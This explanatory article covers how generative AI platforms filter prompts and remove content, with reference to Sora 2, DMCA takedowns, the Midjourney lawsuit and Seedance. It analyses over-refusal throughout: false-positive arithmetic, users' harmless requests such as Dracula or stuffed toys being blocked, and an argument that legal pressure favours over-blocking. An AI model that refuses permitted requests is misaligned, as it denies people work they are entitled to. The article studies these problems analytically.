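# Content filters and takedown requests on generative AI platforms, and the complaints about over-blocking

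## How generative AI platforms block requests and remove content

Generative AI services turn a written request, or prompt, into text, images, video or sound. The companies that run them forbid some uses, such as sexual images of real people or copies of a film studio's characters, and enforce these rules in two ways. Content filters stop a request before or during generation. Takedown procedures remove material already online, usually in response to a complaint, often from a rights holder (the person or company that owns a copyright or controls the use of a likeness).

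Blocking and removal can each be too strict or too lenient. Over-blocking means stopping a harmless request or removing lawful material. When a model or its filter refuses a harmless request, the error is usually called over-refusal. Under-blocking means allowing a request or an item that the rules forbid. The same filter can make both errors, so a studio's lawyers, who mostly see under-blocking, and a hobbyist whose harmless prompt was refused can both have valid complaints about it.

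### One request, several places to stop it

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes the stages of blocking and removal fairly completely. Sora 2, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, generated video with sound and came with a social app where people shared their videos. Suppose a user of that app asks for a clip of two neighbours fighting with swords in a supermarket. The request is silly and harmless, but it has just enough violence to set off a filter.

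Some limits apply before a user enters a prompt. OpenAI barred children under 13 from all its products and set tighter limits for users it believed to be under 18. At launch it also restricted uploads of video and of images showing photorealistic people. Platforms can later loosen such rules without changing the model. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could upload photos of family and friends if they attested that the people in them had agreed.

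OpenAI next ran text and image classifiers over each Sora 2 prompt. A classifier is a smaller automated system that scores a prompt or an output for a forbidden kind of content. If one of them flagged a prompt for a sword fight, Sora 2 never made the video. Blocking a request at this stage saves the computing power needed to make a video that the company would have to throw away. It is also a crude method, because the classifier has to predict what the video would look like from the request alone.

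The model may still refuse a prompt that passes the filters. Many generative models, especially chat assistants, are trained to decline certain requests, and the assistant writes the refusal itself. OpenAI lists no such stage for Sora 2, but it mentions protections in "the model and system". It also ran its safety tests on a "helpful-only" version of the video model, the industry's term for a version not trained to refuse. Some of the safeguards may therefore have been in the model itself, but separate filters did the blocking that OpenAI describes.

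After generation, automated systems scanned the video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts to catch videos whose prompts had slipped past the first filter. OpenAI used classifiers for child sexual abuse material and what it calls a reasoning monitor, a model that takes in several kinds of media and that OpenAI trained specifically to reason about its content policies. Output checks can also catch content the user didn't request. If the model had added a severed arm to the supermarket scene, these checks would have blocked the video even though the prompt was innocent.

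OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to Sora's public feed than to private generations, so a clip could comply with all the generation rules and still be kept out of the feed. The company tried to keep the feed suitable for teenagers, whatever the viewer's age. It also scanned everything in the feed automatically and had human reviewers concentrate on the most serious harms.

Users could report Sora videos, comments, profiles and messages to OpenAI, which could remove the item or penalise the account. OpenAI notified the affected user and gave them a chance to respond. It also honoured takedown requests from creators who believed a Sora video infringed their work.

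Platforms use fingerprint matching to catch removed files when they are uploaded again. Software computes a digital signature from the picture or sound in a file, compares it with signatures of known material, and flags close matches. YouTube's Content ID is the best-known system of this type. OpenAI had related internal tools for reverse-image and audio search, which could trace a video back to Sora.

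Fingerprinting detects copies of existing material, so it is less useful against generated material. A generated image of Darth Vader pushing a shopping trolley, for example, would not match a frame from any film. To block it, a company needs a classifier that recognises the character, which is usually less clear-cut than detecting a copied file. A fingerprint match also doesn't show whether the use is allowed. The uploader may hold a licence or may be quoting ten seconds of a film to criticise it.

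### Notice and takedown under the DMCA

For copyright complaints, the standard procedure comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which the US Congress passed in 1998. Its core is section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*. The section offers online services a bargain, or "safe harbor": a service that removes infringing material on request, and meets some other conditions, owes no money damages for what its users stored there. As the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains, no service has to comply with a notice. Compliance buys the protection. For a site that hosts users' material, the procedure runs like this:

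1. The rights holder sends the service a takedown notice, a formal request to remove a specific item. The notice names the copyrighted work, identifies the offending material well enough for the service to find it, and includes a signature, contact details and a statement of good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the use.
2. The service removes the material "expeditiously" and promptly tells the uploader. The statute sets no number of days. Four days was fast enough in the Second Circuit's *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc* (2026), a ruling from the federal appeals court in New York.
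3. An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice. It must give a name, address and telephone number, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, and declare under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was an error.
4. The service passes the counter-notice to the complainant and restores the material between 10 and 14 business days later, unless the complainant has filed a lawsuit in the meantime.

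Anyone who knowingly makes a material misstatement in a notice or counter-notice owes damages and legal fees to those it injures. Because the misstatement must be knowing, a sender who runs a sloppy automated search and sincerely believes the results is hard to hold liable under this provision.

The procedure also favors removal in other ways. The complainant's declaration under penalty of perjury covers only their authority to act for the owner, while the uploader's covers the substance of the dispute. A service that removes material in good faith and follows the steps on notification and restoration is not liable to the uploader, even if the material turns out to be lawful, but it risks losing its protection if it ignores a valid notice. An uploader who follows the procedure correctly still waits two weeks or more, by which time a topical video may no longer be useful.

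Services must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, so several mistaken notices can put a user's account at risk as well as their files.

DMCA notices cover only copyright, so a person who appears in a photo that someone else took usually has no standing to send one about it. This gap matters most for nonconsensual intimate images, which are sexual or nude images of a real person, genuine or AI-made, shared without that person's consent. A separate federal law, the Take It Down Act, now gives platforms 48 hours to remove them.

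### Whether the protection covers generated material

Congress wrote section 512 with web hosts in mind. The provision relevant to image platforms protects a service from liability for infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user". Someone who uploads a pirated film to a video site has plainly directed the site to store it, but it is less clear what a user directs when they type "Yoda on a skateboard" and a company's model draws Yoda.

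The dispute is part of an ongoing lawsuit that Disney and Universal filed in June 2025 against Midjourney, whose service generates images from prompts. In its answer to the complaint, Midjourney (2025) claimed the safe harbor as one of its defences. It argued that its service helps to create images only at the direction of its users. It also said that it cannot know whether an image infringes until a copyright owner identifies it and explains how somebody is using it, because people also draw famous characters for lawful reasons, such as non-commercial fan art and social commentary. Midjourney argued that the studios should have sent notices with the addresses of specific images, which would also have let the users reply.

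Some courts have read the DMCA's 512(c) safe harbor broadly for ordinary platforms. In *Harrington v. Pinterest*, which Goldman discusses in *DMCA 512(c) Safe Harbor Applies to Embedding*, the safe harbor covered pictures that Pinterest displayed in emails because the emails linked to images on its server. Courts have also long allowed services to automatically convert, copy and play back uploaded videos without losing the safe harbor. A defender of Midjourney could argue that generation is another automatic process that a user starts.

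The entertainment lawyer Robert Rosenberg gave the counter-argument in Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025): "YouTube didn't create the work. Midjourney created the work." On this view, the user only writes a prompt, and the company generates the image with a model it trained on material it chose. *From safe harbours to AI harbours*, an article on adapting the DMCA to generative AI, adds that responsibility for an output is often spread over several actors in a supply chain. The DMCA assumes a simpler arrangement, in which a user uploads a file and a host stores it.

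*McGucken v. Shutterstock*, from February 2026, is the most useful recent guide to when a service keeps its copyright safe harbor, though it did not involve generated images. Elliot McGucken, a photographer, found that other people had uploaded 337 of his pictures to Shutterstock, a marketplace for stock photos. Shutterstock's staff look at each submission for 10 to 20 seconds and approve about 93% of them. The Second Circuit held that a service keeps the safe harbor when it routinely screens for unlawful material or breaches of its terms of service, but loses it when staff apply their own aesthetic, editorial or marketing judgment case by case. The judges could not tell from the record which kind of review Shutterstock did, so they sent the question back to the lower court.

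That test could help or hurt an image generator's claim to the safe harbor. No employee at an AI company picks out the pictures, so on editorial judgment the company may look more passive than a photo library. But the court also quoted the legislative history, under which the safe harbor does not reach material that is on a system through the provider's "own acts or decisions", and generation looks a good deal like the provider's own act. The statute also covers infringement that happens because of storage, and a model has already made its copy before anything is stored. The safe harbor might cover the gallery where Midjourney displays users' pictures but not the making of those pictures. That reading seems to fit the words best, but no ruling in the case has settled it. On 29 September 2026 the judge was still approving arrangements for the studios to inspect training data, as PayAuthors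 reported in *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

Another condition may hurt Midjourney more. A service loses the protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. Midjourney admitted that it can moderate prompts and already blocks nudity and some violence. It also admitted that it had no measures specific to the studios' works, but denied that the law requires any. The studios argued that the same filtering technology could enforce copyright. The law firm Sterne Kessler concluded in *AI IP Year in Review The Media Empire Strikes Back* that Midjourney's moderation had "backfired". This is awkward for anyone who wants companies to filter carefully, because Midjourney's filter against gore became evidence that it could also have filtered copyrighted characters such as Yoda.

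### Why companies block in advance

If a company cannot count on the safe harbor, deleting an infringing output later does not undo the infringement, because the copy has already been made. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement. To prevent infringement, the company has to block the prompt, or block the output before anyone sees it.

The Supreme Court eased this pressure in March 2026, when it threw out a $1 billion verdict against an internet provider in *Cox v. Sony*. The provider had kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were pirating music. Under the ruling, a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and continuing to serve users it knows are infringing is not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright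 Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) expects the ruling to make cases against AI companies over users' conduct harder to win. Two justices, who agreed with the outcome but not the reasoning, warned that internet providers would have little reason to comply with the DMCA.

AI companies still face legal pressure after *Cox*. That ruling concerned responsibility for other people's copying, but the studios also accuse Midjourney of copying directly. Intent also still matters. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), advised AI companies that product design, marketing and internal messages could serve as evidence of inducement. When Midjourney tried to use *Cox* to narrow the case, the studios replied that the ruling leaves room for claims of intentionally promoting infringement, as Law360 reported in *Disney, Warner Fight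 AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. A copyright filter is useful evidence against such claims, because it is harder to accuse a company of advertising famous characters when it blocks them.

Users whose prompts are blocked have almost no leverage. The DMCA lets uploaders file a counter-notice and sets a date for restoring their material, but it doesn't help users whose prompts were refused, because there is no material to restore. Over-blocking loses the company some goodwill and perhaps a subscription, while under-blocking may get it sued, so a cautious legal department would probably prefer filters that block too much.

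### What a 1% error rate means

Most classifiers produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which they block. If the supermarket sword fight scores 0.62 for violence, it passes at a threshold of 0.7 but is blocked at 0.6. Two numbers describe the filter's performance. The catch rate (engineers call it recall) is the share of forbidden requests it blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks.

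The share of a filter's blocks that are mistakes depends on how rare forbidden requests are, as well as on how many of them the filter catches and how many allowed requests it wrongly flags. For example, a hypothetical service receives 10 million prompts a day, of which 0.5% break the rules. Its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Prompts per day | Blocked | Let through |
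|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rules | 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 |
| Harmless | 9,950,000 | 99,500 | 9,850,500 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 147,000 | 9,853,000 |

The filter wrongly blocks 99,500 prompts and correctly blocks 47,500, so 68% of its blocks are wrong, even though it lets 99% of harmless prompts through. A company could truthfully publish the 99% figure and its critics the 68% figure.

In general, if *p* is the share of prompts that break the rules, *r* the catch rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

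share of blocks that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*].

The share of wrong blocks is high mainly because violations are rare. If 5% of prompts were forbidden instead of 0.5%, about 17% of the same filter's blocks would be wrong. At 0.5%, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.48% for correct blocks to outnumber wrong ones. Results from a test set full of forbidden prompts are therefore a poor guide to the share of wrong blocks in daily use.

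Even at a 1% rate, heavy users are also likely to have a harmless prompt blocked at some point. If each harmless prompt has an independent 1% chance of being blocked, a person who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block. In practice, the risk is uneven, and people who write crime fiction or work in a hospital will be blocked repeatedly, while someone who makes birthday cards may never be.

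Using several filters can also increase over-blocking. Suppose a harmless request must pass four filters, each with a 1% false positive rate, and their mistakes are independent. The chance of passing all four is 0.99⁴, or about 96.1%, so the system blocks about 3.9% of harmless prompts. On the invented service, that is about 392,000 prompts a day. If all four filters made exactly the same mistakes, the total would stay at 1%. Real systems presumably fall somewhere in between, since a word like "shoot" can trigger several filters at once.

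Companies still stack filters because each added filter lowers the chance that a violation gets past all of them. Four filters that each catch 95% of forbidden prompts would together miss about one in 160,000 if their errors were independent. The real miss rate is higher because wording designed to fool one filter often fools the next, but extra layers do catch more.

One way a company can respond to complaints about over-blocking is to move its filter's threshold, which is quick but reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Suppose a service lowers its threshold, so that the catch rate rises from 95% to 98% and the false positive rate from 1% to 3%. It stops 1,500 more violations a day but also blocks 199,000 more harmless prompts, about 133 for each extra violation stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the violation. Many people would accept it to block instructions for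 making a nerve agent, but perhaps not to block pictures of cartoon mice. Raising the threshold again has the opposite effect.

The other response is to build a classifier that separates harmless from forbidden requests more accurately, for instance by training it on the harmless prompts that it used to flag or by letting it read the whole conversation instead of a single line. Such a classifier might catch 98% of violations with a false positive rate of 0.5%. The service would then miss 1,000 violations a day instead of 2,500 and wrongly block 49,750 prompts instead of 99,500. This takes longer and costs more than moving the threshold, and the two can be hard to tell apart from outside, because in both cases the company can announce that it now blocks fewer harmless requests. Outsiders also need to know how the catch rate changed on the same test. For Sora 2, OpenAI measured both how well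 the filters caught violations and how well they avoided blocking harmless requests, under the names "not_unsafe" and "not_overrefuse".

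## Sora 2: stricter copyright filters and the complaints that followed

OpenAI launched the Sora 2 video generator and its app on 30 September 2025. Film studios objected that users were filling the app with the studios' characters, and by 8 October users were complaining that they couldn't use it to make a video of Dracula. By the time OpenAI announced the app's closure in March 2026, some observers had blamed the copyright filters for driving users away.

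### Opting out, one character at a time

Rights holders learned of OpenAI's copyright rule only days before the public did. In *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out*, Babu (2025) summarised for Reuters a Wall Street Journal story of 29 September. According to the story, OpenAI had told talent agencies and studios over the previous week that Sora would use copyrighted material unless the owner opted out. But it would depict recognisable public figures only with their permission.

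OpenAI refused blanket opt-out requests covering everything a studio or artist owned, according to Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*. *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025), an article from a Harvard law journal, explains that owners had to fill in a form naming specific characters or flag particular videos. A company with a catalogue like Disney's would have had to list its characters one by one and then watch the feed for any it had missed. Some agencies told the Hollywood Reporter that OpenAI had been "purposely misleading" them by telling some rights holders that they would need to opt out and others that they would not, according to Futurism.

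Like the DMCA's notice system, the opt-out arrangement left copyright owners to police the use of their work. Disney rejected this approach. In a letter quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI*, it told OpenAI to exclude all Disney properties and said it did not have to opt out to keep its rights. That is the usual rule in copyright law, which requires permission to copy unless an exception applies.

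Jackson noted that OpenAI had criticised proposals to let owners opt their work out of AI training, citing "significant implementation challenges", and suggested that blocking a character in Sora's output might be easier than removing it from the training data. If Sora's opt-outs worked this way, the model could still draw Pikachu after an opt-out, and blocking the character depended on a filter detecting it in the prompt or the finished video.

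In Sora 2's first days, the feed included Pikachu stealing Poké Balls from a pharmacy, SpongeBob SquarePants in a Nazi uniform and an invented scene from *The Simpsons*, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* and the outlet's earlier coverage. One popular format put cartoon characters in police bodycam footage of a traffic stop.

Sora had a copyright filter at this point, but it was inconsistent. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute, who saw Nintendo, *South Park* and *Star Wars* characters throughout the feed, asked for Batman at a baseball game with the Joker pitching. Sora blocked the request, citing similarity to "third-party content". Batman's owner may have opted out when others hadn't, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a list of blocked characters.

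### The reversal of 3 October

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed course late on Friday 3 October in a blog post that Cartoon Brew reprinted in full. He promised rights holders "more granular control over generation of characters", similar to the opt-in rule for people's likenesses. They could set conditions on a character's use or forbid it altogether. Altman also proposed sharing revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear. He warned that some videos would still get through that shouldn't, and that getting the system to work well would "take some iteration".

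Altman did not say in the post what would happen to a character whose owner had neither allowed nor forbidden its use. Under an opt-in rule, Sora should refuse to generate the character, but Altman wrote only that the new rules would be "similar" to opt-in. He gave no date beyond "soon".

The filter changed almost at once. 404 Media found that users noticed the change on Saturday 4 October, and The Decoder's *OpenAI suddenly remembers that copyright law exists* reported that Sora had apparently begun to block *South Park* prompts within the previous 24 hours. Few owners could have had time to use any new controls by then. OpenAI had probably decided to block broadly first and reopen characters later as owners agreed, which would explain why the change felt so abrupt.

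OpenAI's offer of more granular controls did not satisfy the studios. On 6 October 2025 their trade body, the Motion Picture Association, published *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2*, in which its chairman, Charles Rivkin, demanded "immediate and decisive action". Rivkin mainly argued that preventing infringement on Sora was OpenAI's responsibility and not the rights holders', whereas more granular controls still leave rights holders with settings to manage.

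In a podcast interview that week, however, Altman said that many rights holders worried that Sora would use their characters too little, according to Tangermann in *OpenAI's Sora Is in Serious Trouble*. He named none of them in the quoted remarks. Disney's licence two months later gives his claim some support, although Disney had first demanded the removal of its characters, and the deal set terms for their use.

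### What users said Sora blocked

The best-documented refusal came from a test by 404 Media, whose reporter typed "Dracula hanging out in Paris" and published a screenshot of the resulting notice that the content might violate "guardrails concerning similarity to third-party content". The outlet also reported refusals for Steamboat Willie, the early version of Mickey Mouse, and for Winnie the Pooh.

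All three characters are in the public domain in the United States. Bram Stoker published *Dracula* in 1897. The US copyright in the first *Winnie-the-Pooh* book expired at the start of 2022, and the copyright in the 1928 cartoon *Steamboat Willie* expired two years later. Disney still owns its film design of Pooh, though, and a model trained on far more images of Disney's bear than of the original book illustrations may well draw Disney's. A filter that checks only the prompt can't detect which version the video will show. OpenAI therefore has some excuse for blocking Pooh, but less for blocking Dracula, since nobody owns a generic vampire in Paris. A check on the finished video could have distinguished the two cases.

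Another well-described case involved no famous characters. In *Sora 2 Pro Moderation Block*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, GunnarAndRiby described trying to make a short film for their son about his stuffed toys, a teddy bear and a rabbit, to open a homemade computer game. The starting image was pixel art that ChatGPT, also an OpenAI product, had drawn from a photo of the toys. Sora 2 Pro blocked the request to animate it. A faster version of the model accepted the request at first but later began blocking it too. Of three attempts with nearly identical images, two worked and the last failed.

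The error message showed only that the moderation system had blocked the request. Another forum member guessed that the toys resembled copyrighted characters and quoted the rules for Sora's API, its interface for developers. Those rules also excluded real people, input images with human faces and anything unsuitable for under-18s. Resemblance to copyrighted characters seems the most likely reason for blocking a bear and a rabbit, but this is still a guess. The inconsistent results suggest a score close to the blocking threshold. Each attempt also produces a slightly different video for the output check to score, so the same request can pass one day and fail the next.

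Most of the other complaints gave few specifics. Almost 300 people replied to one Reddit thread about the change, and one of them wrote, "It's flagging 90% of my requests now." The comment included no prompts and no count. If the user had mostly been asking for Nintendo characters, a 90% refusal rate would mean that the filter was working as intended. Tangermann quoted another user who called Sora "completely boring and useless" with the restrictions, and reported that the app's rating on Apple's App Store stood at 2.9 stars. The comments and the rating show that people were annoyed, but not how many harmless requests Sora refused.

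The same Reddit user made a better argument in the next sentence: "Some videos should be considered fair use." Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, for purposes such as parody and criticism. A filter that recognises SpongeBob cannot reliably tell whether a clip mocks the programme or only uses the character, so it blocks both. Letting owners forbid a character outright has the same effect. Courts decide fair use case by case, so nobody can say what share of the blocked videos would have qualified, but some probably would have.

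*User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025), a study of comments by Sora users, found the same frustrations in a larger body of complaints. People wrote that they had received "a violation for literally nothing", that the system refused things it had allowed the day before, and that they had nowhere to appeal. The study concluded that many users accepted moderation in principle but objected to its opacity. It did not check the blocked prompts, so it doesn't show how often the users were right. But the complaint about inconsistency fits the case of the stuffed toys, where the author had taken care to remove anything that might cause a block and still couldn't find out what the problem was.

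User reports and takedown requests did not help users whose prompts were refused, because both dealt with material already on the app. Neither OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) nor its March 2026 update described a way to challenge a refusal.

Users protested inside the app, and by 8 October some of the most popular videos on Sora were about its moderation. In one, an AI-generated Martin Luther King Jr. said he had a dream that Sora would stop being so strict. In others, the painter Bob Ross found a copyright violation on his canvas. Many of the complaints used LEGO figures, which, as 404 Media pointed out, are themselves a well-known commercial property.

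### What still got through

The tighter filter still missed studio material. TheWrap's reporter tested Sora after the change and soon generated one video with Godzilla dancing in the background and another with *Star Wars* TIE fighters chasing a ship through something like the Death Star trench. Tangermann found new videos of Super Mario and Courage the Cowardly Dog. Warner Bros. Discovery told OpenAI that *Rick and Morty* characters were still appearing, according to a person familiar with the company.

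Some of these results are ambiguous. Godzilla's owner, the Japanese studio Toho, may not have asked OpenAI to block anything. If it didn't, whether the Godzilla result was a failure depends on how Sora treated owners who made no request. The TIE fighters are a clearer failure, because Disney had demanded that OpenAI exclude all its works.

Within a few days, Sora refused to produce a vampire whose copyright had long since expired and produced spacecraft even though their owner had expressly forbidden it. A lower threshold for blocking would explain the first error but should have made the second less likely. The two errors together suggest that the filter was also bad at telling protected designs from unprotected ones, which OpenAI could not fix by adjusting the threshold. But the evidence is limited to a handful of tests by journalists, which show that both errors happened but not how common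 they were. OpenAI may also have been changing the filter between tests.

### The published error rates leave out copyright

OpenAI did measure both errors for other kinds of content. For its launch-day system card, testers wrote thousands of prompts designed to provoke violations. OpenAI ran them through the version of the model that hadn't been trained to refuse, graded the resulting videos, and checked which ones its output filters stopped. The last column below is 100% minus the share of harmless videos that OpenAI reported as passing the filters.

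| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 3.80% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a likeness | 98.40% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.52% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 0.89% |

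The self-harm filter was the strictest, missing only 0.3% of unsafe videos and wrongly blocking more harmless ones than any other filter. That is defensible because a miss could contribute to a death. Violence seems harder to judge. The violence filter missed the most unsafe videos, 4.9%, and still blocked 3% of harmless ones.

These percentages probably overstate how often the output filters blocked ordinary users' harmless videos. If the harmless videos in the test also came from prompts meant to provoke violations, many of them would have been close to breaking the rules, and a birthday greeting is easier to recognize as harmless. But the figures cover only the check on finished videos, and the filter that screened prompts would have added more refusals. The share of blocks that are mistakes also depends on how rare violations are, as in the invented service of the previous section. If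 the violence figures held in daily use and one request in 200 broke the rule, about 86% of that filter's blocks would be mistakes.

Copyright is not one of the six categories. It is also missing from the system card's list of subjects for outside testers, which includes sexual content, extremism, youth safety and the use of people's likenesses. The card came out three days before Altman's reversal, so its results could not have covered the filter that people were complaining about. OpenAI's safety post of March 2026 gave no error rates.

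Copyright filters are harder to test. Graders can usually agree on whether a video shows gore, but whether a video of Elsa breaks the rules depends on who owns the character, what the owner has permitted and perhaps what a court would say about parody. OpenAI could still have tested the easy cases, using a list of public-domain characters and a list of characters whose owners had opted out. The first list would have given a rough rate of wrongful blocks and shown whether Dracula was an isolated case, and the second would have given a rough rate of missed violations.

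### The Disney licence

On 11 December 2025 Disney, which had earlier told OpenAI to remove all its material, agreed to let Sora use more than 200 of its characters. The three-year licence would cover characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and show a selection of users' videos on its streaming service, Disney+. The deal still needed final negotiation and board approval, according to Piracy Monitor's *Disney invests $1B in OpenAI, licenses 200 copyrighted characters*, and the companies expected the first videos in early 2026.

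The licence would have reversed the correct response to many prompts. Refusing to draw Elsa was right in November but would have been an error by spring, even though the picture was the same. A gore filter doesn't have this problem, because a licence doesn't make a gory image acceptable. A copyright filter enforces a list of permissions that someone has to keep up to date.

Disney's deal with OpenAI did not cover actors' likenesses or voices, according to Bloomberg's *Disney Licenses Characters to OpenAI, Takes $1 Billion Stake* (2025). Sora could therefore have shown Woody from *Toy Story*, but not with Tom Hanks's voice. Disney also cared about what its characters did. Its rules for princess merchandise once forbade the princesses to look at each other, according to TheWrap's *RIP Sora*. In *OpenAI’s Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since*, Broderick and Bumas reported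 that Sora users were already making Pixar-style versions of the September 11 attacks, and expected the deal to backfire without serious safeguards.

Some of Disney's artists disliked the deal for other reasons. Dana Terrace, who created the animated series *The Owl House* for the company, warned fans that they would be paying to make videos they wouldn't own. OpenAI and Disney never completed the deal. When Sora closed, Disney dropped its planned investment, and no money had changed hands, a source told Axios.

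### Whether the filters killed the app

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora, one day after publishing the updated safety post. Tangermann had already written in October that copyright guardrails were driving users away. Download figures are an obvious way to test whether strict filters led to the shutdown. The figures below all come from the analytics firm Appfigures, as reported by Broderick and Bumas for the separate app stores and in Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* (2026) for the combined totals.

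| Month | iPhone downloads | Android downloads | Combined total in Neowin |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.7 million (from 30 September) | not yet available | 2.5 million |
| November 2025 | 1.9 million | 1.4 million | 3.2 million |
| December 2025 | 1.5 million | 1.7 million | 2.2 million |
| January 2026 | no figure | no figure | 1.2 million |

Total downloads peaked in November, a month after OpenAI tightened the filter, but the peak came from the Android version, which OpenAI released on 4 November. It therefore doesn't rule out the filter as a cause of falling demand. On iPhones alone, downloads fell by about 30% from October to November and by another 21% in December. The two accounts disagree about December, when the figures for the separate stores add up to 3.2 million and Neowin gives 2.2 million. Neowin's series fits the 32% fall that Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its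 Sora video generation app* (2026) also cited.

Downloads are a weak test in any case, because they include people who later gave up on Sora after repeated refusals. The number of daily users is more relevant. It peaked at around a million shortly after launch and soon fell to less than half of that, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, a summary of the closure from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Broderick and Bumas also found that the accounts reposting Sora videos elsewhere had their biggest successes in the first week or two. The timing fits the theory that people came to make videos of characters like SpongeBob and left when they couldn't.

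Boredom could explain the decline in use about as well as the stricter filters. Novelty apps often lose their audience quickly, and Sora had competitors, including a video app that Meta had released days earlier. Spending in the app also peaked in December, at $540,000, two months after the filters tightened, so at least some users were willing to pay for what the filters still allowed. Separating the two explanations would require data on whether people who met more refusals left sooner, which only OpenAI would have.

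OpenAI blamed Sora's shutdown on a shortage of computing power. "It's always about compute," Altman said in an interview quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*, explaining that the company needed its chips and staff for the next generation of models and agents. A spokesperson gave a similar reason in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. This explanation deserves some caution, because a company is unlikely to admit that customers lost interest in its product. But according to Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, the Wall Street Journal also found that OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding and business products, and that copyright liability was not the motive. Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day.

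The breadth of the closure also suggests that the filters were not the main reason for it. OpenAI ended the developer version along with the app and dropped its plans for video in ChatGPT, which would be an odd response to complaints about one app's moderation. The filters may still have contributed indirectly by driving users away, since a shrinking audience makes it harder to justify giving an app scarce chips. But OpenAI might have been sued if it had kept allowing the characters, as Disney and Universal were already suing Midjourney over similar material.

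The Sora app and website went offline on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026) gave 24 September as the end date for the API. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on an effort to bring the model back. According to a Chinese summary, *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up whose founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head, Bill Peebles. The start-up planned to sell it as a tool for professional film-makers. The two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model itself.

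## Seedance and Midjourney: copyright filters under pressure from film studios

Six weeks before OpenAI announced the end of Sora, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a video generator called Seedance 2.0. Film studios objected that people were using it to make videos of the studios' characters, as they had with Sora. ByteDance added filters and in August 2026 signed an agreement with the studios' trade body. Midjourney, the image generator that Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, is still fighting in court. In October 2026 a start-up that audits AI models ranked Midjourney's model worst of 15 for reproducing studio characters and found that ByteDance's model had improved. The published results don't include how many harmless requests either company blocks.

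### The studios' letters to ByteDance

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026, at first in China. A realistic clip of Tom Cruise brawling with Brad Pitt soon went viral. Other users made new endings for *Game of Thrones* and fights between Thanos and Superman, according to Davies's Los Angeles Times article *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*.

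On launch day the Motion Picture Association (2026), or MPA, accused ByteDance of operating "without meaningful safeguards against infringement". Over the next week Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures each sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand that usually threatens a lawsuit. The studios wanted ByteDance to change the product, so they did not just send DMCA notices about specific videos. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, from DeepLearning.AI, the studios told the company to stop training on their works and to block users from generating clips based on them.

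ByteDance promised to "strengthen current safeguards", AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026) reported on 16 February. ByteDance's statement described the problem as unauthorised use of intellectual property and likenesses "by users". The MPA rejected that description in a letter on 20 February, arguing that ByteDance itself had trained the model on the studios' works, released it without guardrails and reproduced their characters. It called the infringement a "feature, not a bug". This was the MPA's first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*. The MPA gave ByteDance a week to confirm in writing what it had changed. Midjourney and the studios also disagree over who does the copying.

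US senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch told ByteDance to shut down Seedance 2.0 and called its promised safeguards a "delay tactic". Their letter appears in *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, published by Blackburn's office.

### Blocking real faces and famous characters

ByteDance instead released Seedance 2.0 more widely, but with new restrictions. In late March it began offering the model outside China to paying users of CapCut, its video-editing app. The first seven countries were in Southeast Asia and Latin America, and US users got access on 7 April. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes checks on prompts, uploaded material and the finished video before the user sees it.

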